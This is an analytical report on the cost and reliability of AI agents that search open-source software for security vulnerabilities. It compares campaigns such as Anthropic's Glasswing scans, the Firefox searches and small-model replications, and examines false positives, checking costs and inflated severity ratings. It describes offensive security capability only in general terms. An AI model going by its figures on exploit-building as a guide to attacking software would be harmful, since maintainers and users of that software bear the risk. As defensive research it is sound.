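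Yu warned against applying the figure to other software. There are more than a million WordPress plugins, many maintained by volunteers with no security budget, and their code varies greatly in quality. People can also usually find vulnerabilities cheaply in neglected code, so a low cost per finding there does not by itself show that AI has cut the cost by a large factor.

The second campaign is more informative about well-tested software. The Next Web's *An AI agent found 21 zero-days in FFmpeg for $1,000* describes a search of FFmpeg by depthfirst, a security start-up. The company's agent scanned about 1.5 million lines of code and produced a working demonstration for each of 21 vulnerabilities. Depthfirst put the computing cost at around $1,000, or $48 per vulnerability. Nine of the vulnerabilities had CVE numbers, and the other twelve had fixes but no numbers yet.

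The article compares this with the $10,000 that Anthropic spent on FFmpeg and reports depthfirst's claim that it did comparable work for a tenth of the cost. That comparison uses total costs, and if Anthropic's search found 210 flaws, the two searches cost the same per flaw. Depthfirst's figure also covers the computing for one successful scan but not whatever the start-up spent on building the agent.

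| Campaign | Reported or implied cost | Findings | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenBSD | under $20,000 | several dozen | under $417 to $833, if 24 to 48 |
| Anthropic, FFmpeg | about $10,000 | no total | unknown |
| TrendAI and CHT Security, WordPress plugins | at least $6,000 | more than 300 | about $20 |
| depthfirst, FFmpeg | about $1,000 | 21 | about $48 |

The costs per finding in the table differ by a factor of about 40. It's unclear how much of that difference comes from the tools, because the software tested and the evidence behind each finding also differ. Depthfirst's cost per finding deserves the most weight because it has an exact count, a demonstration of every flaw and a heavily tested target.

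Forkast reports that AI agents in a Quantro Security study needed a median of $2.83 in computing and 11 minutes to produce a verified proof of concept, meaning a working demonstration of a flaw. The flaws were already public, so these figures don't include the cost or time of finding them.

### Large counts without a price

Other companies have published counts and times but not what they spent. The largest count comes from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* reports that an automated system called NOVA analysed 3,915 open-source projects in two months and found 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities. "Confirmed" means the system reproduced the flaw in a clean environment, which is weaker evidence than acceptance by the project's maintainers.

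Unit 42 compares this with OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, which helped identify and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects between 2016 and August 2023. If we count that period as seven years, OSS-Fuzz averaged about 120 vulnerabilities a month. NOVA averaged about 7,000, nearly 60 times as many.

Much of the difference comes from the kinds of flaws each system looks for. Only 1,121 of NOVA's findings are of kinds that suit fuzzing, such as memory errors. That is about 560 a month, or less than five times the OSS-Fuzz rate. But NOVA examined only 39 projects in C and C++, the languages where memory errors are most common, so its advantage per project may be much larger. Unit 42 does not say what it spent on models or staff, so neither ratio can be used to compare costs.

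The count of 14,090 may include some flaws more than once. NOVA identified 4,141 cases in which an application could reach a flaw in another package that it relied on. If the count includes these cases, the number of distinct flaws is closer to 10,000. The number of findings rated High or Critical is 4,030 under version 3.1 of the standard severity score and 5,600 under version 4.0.

OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* reports that the tool examined 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity vulnerabilities. That is about one serious finding for every 106 changes, but the cost is unknown.

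*Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, an AI Model for Cybersecurity* (ThaiCERT, 2026) reports Google's comparison of three models on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities, the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. These counts can't be converted into relative costs without knowing what each model's run cost. Google also said that its researchers used the specialised model to find two flaws in its own services within two hours. Like the $50 figure for the OpenBSD run, this time is for a success that the company chose to report.

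Microsoft's MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents, helped researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws*. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) credits the findings to close collaboration between three of the company's security teams. The cost of finding the 16 flaws should include those teams' working time, which could easily exceed the cost of the tokens.

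### What the cost of a run consists of

An agent works through a long series of exchanges with a model, and at each turn it may resend much of what it has already read and done. A long search can therefore use millions of tokens. Lu and Chen examined 200 runs by four agents and found that they used 776.6 million tokens, or about 3.9 million per run. The average task used between 1.0 million and 14.5 million tokens, depending on the agent and its add-ons.

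They classified each turn by its purpose. Locating and understanding code used 43.1 percent of the tokens, and working out what might be wrong and how to trigger it used another 17.3 percent. The split between the two is uncertain because a review of the labels moved about 3,000 turns from the first to the second, though their combined share hardly changed.

These shares limit how much a better way of reading code could save. If cost were proportional to tokens, making all code reading free would cut the cost of a run by a factor of 1.8, and making the reasoning free as well would cut it by a factor of 2.5. A tenfold reduction would therefore also need cheaper tokens, fewer failed runs or savings in the remaining work.

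Failed runs are a substantial expense. Of the 200 runs, 67 never triggered a flaw, and in 38 of those, Lu and Chen saw no sign that the agent had received feedback from testing a possible input. The task was also easier than a real search, because each agent began with a specified entry point into the program.

Lu and Chen tested four existing methods for reducing costs. They paired each of 160 runs that used one of these methods with a run by the same agent on the same task without it. Both runs succeeded and the run with the method cost less in only 39 pairs, or 24.4 percent.

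Cost comparisons have to include failed runs, because leaving them out can reverse the result. AgentDiet, a method that compresses the agent's history, reduced Codex's total cost over ten tasks by 26 percent, but on the seven tasks that Codex solved both with and without it, the cost rose by 10 percent. The saving came entirely from the other three tasks.

Lu and Chen then built their own interface, AVRI, which records what the agent has learned about the code so that it has less to reread. On 20 new tasks, AVRI cut Codex's cost by 18.0 percent, from $132.65 to $108.75, and that of another agent, OpenCode, by 23.7 percent, from $4.38 to $3.34, without lowering either agent's success rate. The test had only one run per task, so the exact savings could change on a repeat.

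The cost gap between the two agents was much larger than either saving. Without AVRI, OpenCode cost a thirtieth as much as Codex and solved all 20 tasks, while Codex solved 17. The agents used different models and harnesses, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. But it shows that the cost of one vendor's run may be a poor estimate of what the task needs to cost.

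### What the published totals leave out

The WordPress campaign gives enough detail to estimate some of the missing expenses. Yu said that his team needed 30 to 60 minutes to check each vulnerability by hand. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, that adds $75 to $150 to the reported $20. If the three days the researchers spent building their system amounted to 24 working hours for one person, that work would have cost $3,600 at the same rate, or $12 for each of 300 findings. The total would then be $107 to $182 per vulnerability, about five to nine times the reported figure.

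Development can cost far more than that. Lee Klarich, chief product officer of Palo Alto Networks, told Axios that the company had spent "a tremendous amount of time" building its harness. Microsoft's *From research to reality* gives a rare figure for the tokens used in development. Team Atlanta used more than 100 billion tokens from a single OpenAI model during the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year US government competition to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. At a hypothetical average price of $1 per million tokens, those tokens would cost more than $100,000, not including other models or salaries.

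How much development adds to the cost of each finding depends on how often people use the finished system. A development cost of $100,000 adds $2,500 per finding if spread over 40 findings, but $10 if spread over 10,000. A cost per finding that excludes development can be a reasonable estimate for the next search with an existing harness, but it is too low for an organisation that has to build one first.

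Staff time is missing from most of the totals too. Anthropic hired professional contractors to check its reports by hand before sending them to maintainers, but the $20,000 for OpenBSD covers runs of the harness. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme for open-source projects, security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them. Google has estimated the time it saves at a later stage, which a figure for search costs would not include. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* reports that sorting a single security report used to take someone 5 to 30 minutes, and that automation now saves the Chrome team hundreds of hours a month.

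A developer that runs its own model may pay a different price from its customers. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* gives the list price of Mythos Preview as $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.7. Carlini and colleagues report the OpenBSD total but not the number of tokens or the price per token. If they used the list price, the same tokens would have cost under $4,000 with Opus 4.7, though that model might have found fewer flaws. If they used Anthropic's internal computing cost, an outside customer could have paid considerably more than $20,000 for the same search.

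## How many AI findings survive checking, and what does the checking cost?

Most published search costs exclude the cost of checking the model's reports. There is enough public data to follow reports from the model to the fix in two cases: Anthropic's scans of open-source software under Project Glasswing, and two searches of the Firefox browser.

### The Glasswing counts

By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the number of findings at each stage as of that date, and Anthropic (2026) posts later counts on a public dashboard.

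| Stage | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed upstream | 97 | 629 |
| Advisories | 88 | 733 |

The May reports went to 281 projects, according to the dashboard text that Openwall (2026) reproduced at the time, and the November reports went to 680 projects.

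A row in the table is not always a subset of the row above it. Of the 1,596 reports in May, 1,129 had gone straight to maintainers who asked for them, so only 467 had passed outside review. Another 827 confirmed flaws that Anthropic estimated to be of High or Critical severity had not yet been reported.

Maintainers had heard about only 7 percent of the May candidates and had fixed 0.4 percent. Of the flaws reported to them, they had fixed 6 percent as of May and 12 percent as of November. In May, Anthropic said the share was low because many reports were recent, maintainers were overloaded, and it had probably missed some fixes released without an advisory. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, using Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security tool.

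Sources disagree on whether 217 or 629 flaws were fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives 217 for November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, traces the difference to Anthropic's public ledger, where 217 entries have the status "fixed". The count of 629 is the better measure of repairs because it also includes flaws that maintainers repaired without answering the report.

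The advisory counts are harder to compare because the 88 in May were all for fixed flaws, while the 733 in November include identifiers for unfixed ones. One flaw can also have two identifiers.

### What the reviewed sample can tell us

Outside reviewers had not examined 21,119 of the May candidates. Applying the 90.8 percent rate to them would give about 19,200 more real flaws, but this assumes that the reviewed candidates resemble the rest. Echo, the software supply-chain company whose analysis Help Net Security reports, warns that the reviewers probably didn't receive a random selection.

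Anthropic's own figures support the warning. Claude had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates (27 percent) High or Critical, but the 1,752 reviewed candidates with those ratings made up about 92 percent of all reviews. The percentage is approximate because Anthropic assessed a small number of the 1,752 itself. Reviewers had seen more than a quarter of the candidates rated High or Critical and less than 1 percent of the others. If Claude gives higher ratings when it has stronger evidence, such as a working demonstration, the reviewed candidates would also be more likely to be real than the rest.

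The overall rate could be anywhere from 7.5 percent, if none of the unreviewed candidates were real, to 99 percent, if all of them were. If half were real, it would be 53 percent. Checking a random sample of 400 would narrow the estimate to within about five percentage points. At an hour per candidate and a hypothetical $150 an hour, that would cost $60,000.

The later counts give some reason for optimism. Between May and November, the firms reviewed another 4,476 candidates and judged 4,283 of them real, or 96 percent. If they had reviewed the most promising candidates first, the rate should have fallen. But newer models produced some of the later candidates, and Anthropic still prioritizes those rated high in severity. The November rate is based on only 17 percent of all candidates, so the rate among the rest could be lower.

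The true positive rate also depends on which findings count as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Penetration testers checked 97 High and Critical findings from an early version of OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). They judged 85 suitable for disclosure, 11 genuine but already known or repeated, and one invalid. That is a true positive rate of 99 percent, but only 88 percent of the findings were new and worth reporting.

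Duplicates also inflate the candidate count. Anthropic's glossary defines a ledger duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to more than 1,650 in November, out of 7,349 entries. VulnCheck interprets this as other people finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back, which doesn't match the glossary's definition. If the same share of all 37,966 candidates were duplicates, about 29,400 distinct ones would remain.

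### The two Firefox searches

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks searching nearly 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Carlini and colleagues say all of them were true positives, while Pesoli and colleagues calculate an acceptance rate of 19.6 percent from the same reports.

Both figures can be correct, because they measure different things. All 112 reports described real bugs, and Mozilla classed 22 of them (19.6 percent) as security vulnerabilities, including 14 of high severity. The other 90 may still be useful to a developer who wants a more reliable browser. But someone paying for vulnerabilities would have to review about five reports to find each one, and eight to find each high-severity one.

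The later scan of curl shows the same gap. In the full tally given earlier, the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities (11 percent) and classed 36 as plain bugs, so 91 percent of the reports described a real bug. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives an interim count, when the maintainers had assessed 34 reports. They had confirmed six vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and decided that 19 reports were not vulnerabilities.

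VulnCheck treats curl's rejections as a reason to doubt Anthropic's 94.2 percent rate. The rejections are a good reason not to use that rate to predict what maintainers will accept, but they don't show that the outside firms made mistakes, because Anthropic's definition includes real bugs outside a project's threat model (the project's account of the attacks it intends to resist).

Mozilla then used Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 and found 271 flaws. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The total was 12.3 times the number from the Opus 4.6 search, but the share rated high severity barely changed, rising from 64 to 66 percent.

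The ratio of 12.3 is more useful than most such figures because it counts only confirmed vulnerabilities on both sides, but it doesn't measure the change in cost or accuracy. Pesoli and colleagues describe the second effort as a much larger operation, in which Mozilla ran many searches in parallel on its existing fuzzing infrastructure, removed duplicates and tested patches. There is no published count of the candidates rejected in finding the 271 flaws, so we can't calculate an acceptance rate to compare with 19.6 percent.

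### How well the severity ratings hold up

A model's severity ratings determine which reports people read first, but they have been less reliable than its findings. Twenty-seven of the 88 advisories in May had CVE numbers. Echo compared Mythos's ratings for those flaws with independent scores and the maintainers' assessments.

| Severity | Mythos's rating | Rating after outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
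| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Checking changed 14 of the 27 severity ratings. Mythos had overstated the severity in 13 of those cases, and the other was a flaw in jq, a command-line tool for handling data. Only one of the eight Critical ratings stayed the same.

In April, Anthropic had reported much better agreement than the 48 percent exact agreement in Echo's comparison. According to Carlini and colleagues, expert contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave exactly the same severity as Claude in 89 percent of them, and were within one level in 98 percent.

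The severity ratings probably differ partly because the assessors knew different things. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running jobs. Mythos rated the flaw Critical because an attacker could interfere with other customers' work, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of ten because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Mythos also rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO Critical, while an outside firm rated it High and the maintainers rated it Medium. An attack on MinIO required the cluster's root credential and gave only read access. A contractor working from the source code and Claude's report could easily miss how people deploy the software.

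That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's own reviewers also agreed with Claude's ratings less often. Of the 1,752 findings that Claude had rated High or Critical by May, reviewers judged 1,587 real but only 1,094 High or Critical, so they lowered 31 percent of the real ones to Medium or Low. In the April sample, no more than 11 percent of the ratings had changed. The April reports may have been easier to rate, since the team was concentrating on memory errors and sent its most severe findings for review. If the contractors saw Claude's rating before choosing their own, that would also have raised agreement.

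Echo's sample is so small that its one-in-eight survival rate for Critical ratings is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to 53 percent. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) made a larger comparison and also found that maintainers rated findings as less severe than Claude did. Of the findings in the ledger that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent High or Critical, and maintainers 51.3 percent. By the maintainers' ratings, each High or Critical flaw in that group would have cost 1.8 times as much to find as Claude's ratings imply.

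Maintainers' ratings are the better basis for calculating the cost per serious vulnerability because maintainers know which attacks are realistic, though they may sometimes underrate flaws in their own software.

### What it costs to check a report

Nobody outside Mozilla and Anthropic knows how many hours went into checking the 112 Firefox reports. Pesoli and colleagues instead estimate a range, using half an hour to two hours per report and a full hourly cost of $100 to $250:

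Low estimate: 112 × 0.5 hours × $100 = $5,600
High estimate: 112 × 2 hours × $250 = $56,000

The checking cost works out to $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities, or $400 to $4,000 each if divided among only the 14 high-severity ones. The search has no published price. If it cost between $5,000 and $20,000, as Pesoli and colleagues suppose for comparison, it would add $227 to $909 per vulnerability, bringing the total for search and checking to about $480 to $3,450.

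The tenfold range comes entirely from these assumptions. The WordPress researchers' figure of 30 to 60 minutes per flaw supports the lower half of the time range. The curl team spent several hours on five reports, which suggests that people who know the software well can take longer when they have to decide whether an unusual behaviour is a vulnerability. Reports with reliable automatic evidence, like those for Firefox, should take less time than reports that contain only an argument.

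In November, 31,590 of Glasswing's candidates had no outside review. Under the same assumptions, checking them all would take about 16,000 to 63,000 hours and cost $1.6 million to $15.8 million. Even the high cost estimate is less than a sixth of the $100 million in model credits that Anthropic offered with the programme, so a shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than money.

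Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company's human capacity to validate findings is still the bottleneck. The pace of review supports this. Between May 22 and November 2, Claude produced about 91 candidates a day, while the outside firms reviewed about 27. At that rate, the firms would need more than three years to clear the existing backlog, even if Claude found nothing new.

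To shorten the wait, Anthropic offers an optional fast track for projects that want reports before any human review (*OSS Scanner*, 2026). Maintainers who choose it must do the checking themselves, and they may receive more than one report of the same flaw. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. The November dashboard counts 3,225, because Anthropic removed many duplicates and some withdrawn findings from the total. If duplicates make up most of the difference, maintainers received about one repeated report for every two distinct ones.

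Maintainers may act sooner on reports that someone has already verified. KIberblick runs a small AI search in which someone checks every finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it. It reports 120 findings in 15 projects, with 80 percent of the findings now fixed, compared with 12 percent of Anthropic's reports. The difference is consistent with this view, but the projects and flaws also differ, and 120 reports spread over 15 projects are easier to handle than thousands.

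### Why some flaws are cheap to confirm

The high accuracy of the Firefox reports depended on AddressSanitizer, a tool that predates AI agents. It adds checks to a program when a developer builds it. It marks the areas around each block of memory, and any blocks the program has finished using, as off limits. If the program then reads or writes there, the tool stops it and reports where the error happened.

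An agent that suspects a memory error can write an input, run the program and see whether AddressSanitizer reports anything. If it does, nobody has to judge whether the model's explanation is convincing. Carlini and colleagues say that AddressSanitizer separates real bugs from invented ones perfectly, and that they had not yet seen a false positive in FFmpeg.

AddressSanitizer doesn't show whether a bug matters. An error may occur only when a test calls an internal function in a way that the finished program never does, or only in a configuration that nobody uses. People still have to work out whether an attacker could reach the bug, whether someone has already reported it and how serious it is. This is why automatic confirmation in Firefox could be perfect while only one report in five was a vulnerability.

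Logic flaws are harder to check because the program works exactly as written. On a photo site, for example, any signed-in user might be able to open another person's private album by changing a number in the address. The program doesn't crash or produce a memory error. This is a flaw only because albums are supposed to be private, and a general-purpose tool cannot determine that. Pesoli and colleagues give authorisation errors and broken trust boundaries as examples of this problem. Recognising them requires knowing which users may do what and which states should be impossible.

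That knowledge differs between programs, so a check for one rarely works for another. Developers can write some of this knowledge as tests. For the photo site, a test could create two accounts and confirm that neither can open the other's album. The test would run as quickly as AddressSanitizer, but someone has to think of the rule first, and a model that writes the rule itself may get it wrong.

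Some logic flaws can be demonstrated convincingly. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library, and built an exploit that could forge certificates, the digital documents proving a website's identity. A library that accepts a forged certificate has clearly failed, so a reviewer can confirm the result without following all of the model's reasoning.

Projects can also supply the missing knowledge in advance. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes giving the scanner each project's threat model so that it would leave out behaviour the project had already accepted, and reports low levels of false positives. Three of the four reported flaws that curl rejected in the spring were documented behaviour, and supplying a threat model should prevent that kind of mistake.

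Most of the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, so Glasswing's accuracy so far mainly reflects flaws that machines can confirm. Its accuracy on logic flaws could be considerably lower.

### Are fewer false positives the main gain?

Epoch AI argues that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding vulnerabilities probably comes mostly from a lower rate of false positives and better prioritisation. Earlier models could already find many flaws, but Mythos is much better at building exploits. A working exploit helps show that a suspected flaw is real.

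The invented campaign from earlier shows how large this effect could be. Each candidate cost $20 in model use, and the person checking it cost $150 an hour. The cases in the table differ only in the share of candidates that are real vulnerabilities and the time needed to check each one.

| Share of candidates confirmed | Cost per confirmed finding, one hour per check | Cost per confirmed finding, six minutes per check |
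|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3,400 | $700 |
| 20% | $850 | $175 |
| 90% | $189 | $39 |

If the price of the model and the number of candidates stay the same, raising the confirmed share from 20 to 90 percent cuts the cost per confirmed finding by a factor of 4.5. If each report also includes a demonstration that takes six minutes to check, the cost falls by a factor of 22.

People who receive AI vulnerability reports say the reports have improved. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that AI reports from about 18 months earlier were "appalling", while Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Arapov said an engineer can verify a report right away when it includes a working exploit. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considers Mythos's false positive rate better than human testers'.

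The evidence for better prioritisation is weaker. A team that worked through Echo's 27 flaws in the order of Mythos's ratings would have started with eight rated Critical, seven of which were less serious. Mythos may still rank flaws better than earlier models did, but its ratings don't yet remove the need for a person to assess the impact.

The saving from fewer false positives also depends on whether the buyer counts every real bug or only vulnerabilities. In curl's case, 91 percent of the findings were real bugs and 11 percent were vulnerabilities. At those rates, the hypothetical campaign, with an hour for each check, would cost $187 per real bug and $1,530 per vulnerability. A tool that reports fewer false positives saves a lot of checking, but most of its remaining findings can still be bugs that no attacker could use.

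## Do the gains come from better models, better harnesses or more spending?

A company may find several times as many vulnerabilities as it did a year before because it used a stronger model, improved its harness, spent more money, or searched software that nobody had examined with AI. These changes often happen together, and extra spending doesn't by itself make each finding cheaper.

*Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model, a general-purpose harness such as Codex, and a "playbook" of instructions for finding vulnerabilities. Improving any of these can produce more findings, but how much each improvement helps depends on the other two parts.

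*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) illustrates the problem with a search of about 150 files of one program for flaws that were not yet public. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5 and for GLM-5.1, a cheaper model that anyone can download. Each model ran once with a prompt that only asked it to look for vulnerabilities and once with an engineered prompt that listed types of flaw and explained how to avoid false positives.

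| Model | Prompt | Confirmed flaws per run | Cost per run | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | bare | 30.5 | $13.30 | $0.44 |
| GLM-5.1 | engineered | 71.5 | $70.80 | $0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 | bare | 80.0 | $99.70 | $1.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | engineered | 86.5 | $108.20 | $1.25 |

A team that moved from the first row to the last would find 56 more flaws per run. If it changed the prompt first, the prompt would account for 41 of them (73 percent), but if it changed the model first, the prompt would account for 6.5 (12 percent). The model would account for the rest in each case. Spending would rise eightfold, and each flaw would cost nearly three times as much.

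These figures are averages of two runs on one program, and the two models also used different software to read files and run commands. "Confirmed" means that a finding passed a second check by the same model, a review by a different model and a practical test, not that maintainers accepted it.

### The surge in the spring of 2026

Epoch AI counted the High and Critical CVEs of 21 notable organisations around the release of Mythos Preview. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times the baseline in May. Epoch AI expected these figures to grow because vulnerabilities take time to reach the public record.

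The organisations in Project Glasswing received the model on April 7, with up to $100 million in credits to use it, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the total investment. Given this spending, Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage on a fixed budget is unclear, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for as much money. Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks does show a clear jump, but those benchmarks mostly measure how well models build exploits rather than find flaws.

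A budget of that size could produce a surge even at the old prices. At the $17,300 per search that RAND's interviews implied, $100 million would pay for about 5,800 human searches, but nobody could have hired enough skilled people to do them within two months. Even if the cost per finding hadn't fallen, AI would have let these organisations expand their searches much faster than before.

The April figure also probably includes some flaws found with earlier tools rather than Mythos Preview. The partners had the model for only about three weeks of that month, and developers usually fix a flaw before they publish its CVE.

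### Small models and the right piece of code

The start-up AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, tested whether the discoveries needed a model like Mythos. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function containing a 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased. All eight detected the flaw, including the smallest, which cost $0.11 per million tokens.

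However, giving a model the right function removes most of the search, which in the FreeBSD kernel covers about 35,000 files. Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, also explained in the prompt that the function handled data from the network. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would do in an autonomous scan.

The test also had no penalty for false alarms, so a model that called every function vulnerable would have passed. After a reader raised this problem, Fort tried the repaired version of the function. In 13 of 19 runs across seven models, the model wrongly reported that it was still vulnerable. A repaired function looks much like a vulnerable one, so the false alarm rate on ordinary code should be far lower. But even if a model wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the kernel's files, there would be 350 false reports to check. At an hour each and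 a hypothetical $150 an hour, checking them would cost $52,500.

The models did much worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on how very large numbers wrap around. Only one of the eight identified the full chain of events behind it, and another labelled the code secure.

### Searching whole programs with cheaper models

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the main objection by scanning the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's range. For each file, the model wrote a briefing, looked for flaws in the code and then reviewed its own findings over several rounds. After ten hours, hundreds of findings remained. Fort ranked them by confidence and used coding assistants to examine the top 30 to 40, several of which were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them, and the project's security team began investigating another, a 26-year-old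 memory error of uncertain severity.

Model use cost under $100 in total for both this scan and a scan of OpenBSD, including all the related tests. Paying a person $150 an hour to spend an hour on each of the 30 to 40 candidates would have added $4,500 to $6,000. Fort also tested small models on the file that contained Anthropic's showcased flaw, and most detected it in at least two of three runs. Those tests don't show whether the flaw would have ranked among the top 40 in a scan of the whole kernel.

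Fort ran three models through both tests on this flaw, which gives a rough measure of the harness's effect. When the models saw only the function and answered once, they found the flaw in all nine runs but raised a false alarm on the repaired code in four of nine. With the whole file and several rounds of review, they found it in six of nine and raised one false alarm. The harness seems to have removed most of the false alarms but caused some misses, though the longer input may also have caused misses.

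Niels Provos, who committed the flawed OpenBSD code in 1998, tried to reproduce the flaw's discovery with commercially available models and described the work on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. An early version of his harness, IronCurtain, identified the flaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but couldn't demonstrate it. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced a demonstration with some manual steering. This replication has the same weakness as AISLE's first test, because Provos already knew which code to search.

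The later runs, made after improvements to the harness, are better evidence. They found unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. GLM-5.1 found one of them, an 18-year-old flaw in how a library allocates memory. Each investigation with either Claude model used about 10 million tokens and cost $150 with Opus or $30 with Sonnet. GLM-5.1 used 27 million tokens but cost about the same as Sonnet. Provos doesn't report how many investigations found nothing, so the cost per finding may be several times higher.

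*Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared earlier as an add-on to Codex, is also a complete agent. It used the inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5 to suggest flaws in every file, and the stronger Sonnet 4.6 to build inputs that would trigger the most promising ones. Revelio reports a flaw only if a tool such as AddressSanitizer detects the error when the program runs. In seven projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for five to eight years, it found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities for $300, or about $16 each. Maintainers fixed ten within about two weeks, so the cost per fixed vulnerability was $30.

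Those prices exclude the cost of the researchers' own checking. The exact average is also uncertain, because the project page *Agent Harness Is as Important as the Model for Cybersecurity*, by Hou, Wang and colleagues, reports 14 confirmed issues in nine projects for the same $300, or about $21 each.

Bajaj and colleagues covered the widest range of software, using general-purpose models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They found around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, and more than 20 of the bugs have CVE numbers. Their agents also reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications. A second round of AI triage halved the number of reports, but people still had to check the rest by hand and found many false positives. Most of the suspected flaws in Windows drivers were also false positives. The paper is good evidence that models without special security training could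 find serious flaws, but it gives no budget, so it doesn't show whether they could do so cheaply.

These attempts suggest that finding old flaws in well-tested software didn't require Mythos Preview. None included a run of Mythos on the same code with the same budget, so they don't show how much it would have saved.

### How much the harness adds

Hou and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 throughout to isolate the effect of the harness. With a bare prompt, the model found 6 vulnerabilities at $16.74 each. Describing Revelio's two stages in the prompt raised the number to 7, and asking for a structured list of suspected flaws raised it to 11. With the full harness, which enforces the stages in code, the model found 14 at $8.43 each, about half as much, and false reports were eliminated. Total spending rose only from about $100 to $118, so most of the gain came from the harness.

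Their comparison with other agents is harder to interpret because the budgets differed. For each of 100 programs, the researchers gave each agent the file containing a known flaw and counted every vulnerability the agent could demonstrate.

| Agent | Vulnerabilities | Cost per vulnerability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorcar with Opus 4.7 | 31 | $6.27 | $194 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 39 | $8.96 | $349 |
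| Claude Code, mainly with Opus 4.7 | 55 | $16.20 | $891 |
| Revelio with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 175 | $9.10 | $1,593 |

Revelio found 5.6 times as many vulnerabilities as Sorcar but spent 8.2 times as much. It clearly did better than Claude Code, finding more than three times as many vulnerabilities for less than twice the money. Whether it would beat Sorcar on an equal budget depends on what Sorcar would have found with another $1,400.

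A harness can help a weaker model by giving it an easier task. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) turned past security fixes into 1,033 rules that point to suspicious places in new code. Each agent then judged one place against one rule, which a small model can often do. Across 14 programs, the system reported 2,933 findings, and running the software produced evidence for 644 of them.

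A harness can also make sure that the model reads everything. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test on a then-unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. An autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A model running on the researcher's own hardware, with a simple harness that went through every file, found it every time. But that review used 120 million tokens, twice as many as the agent, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra reading.

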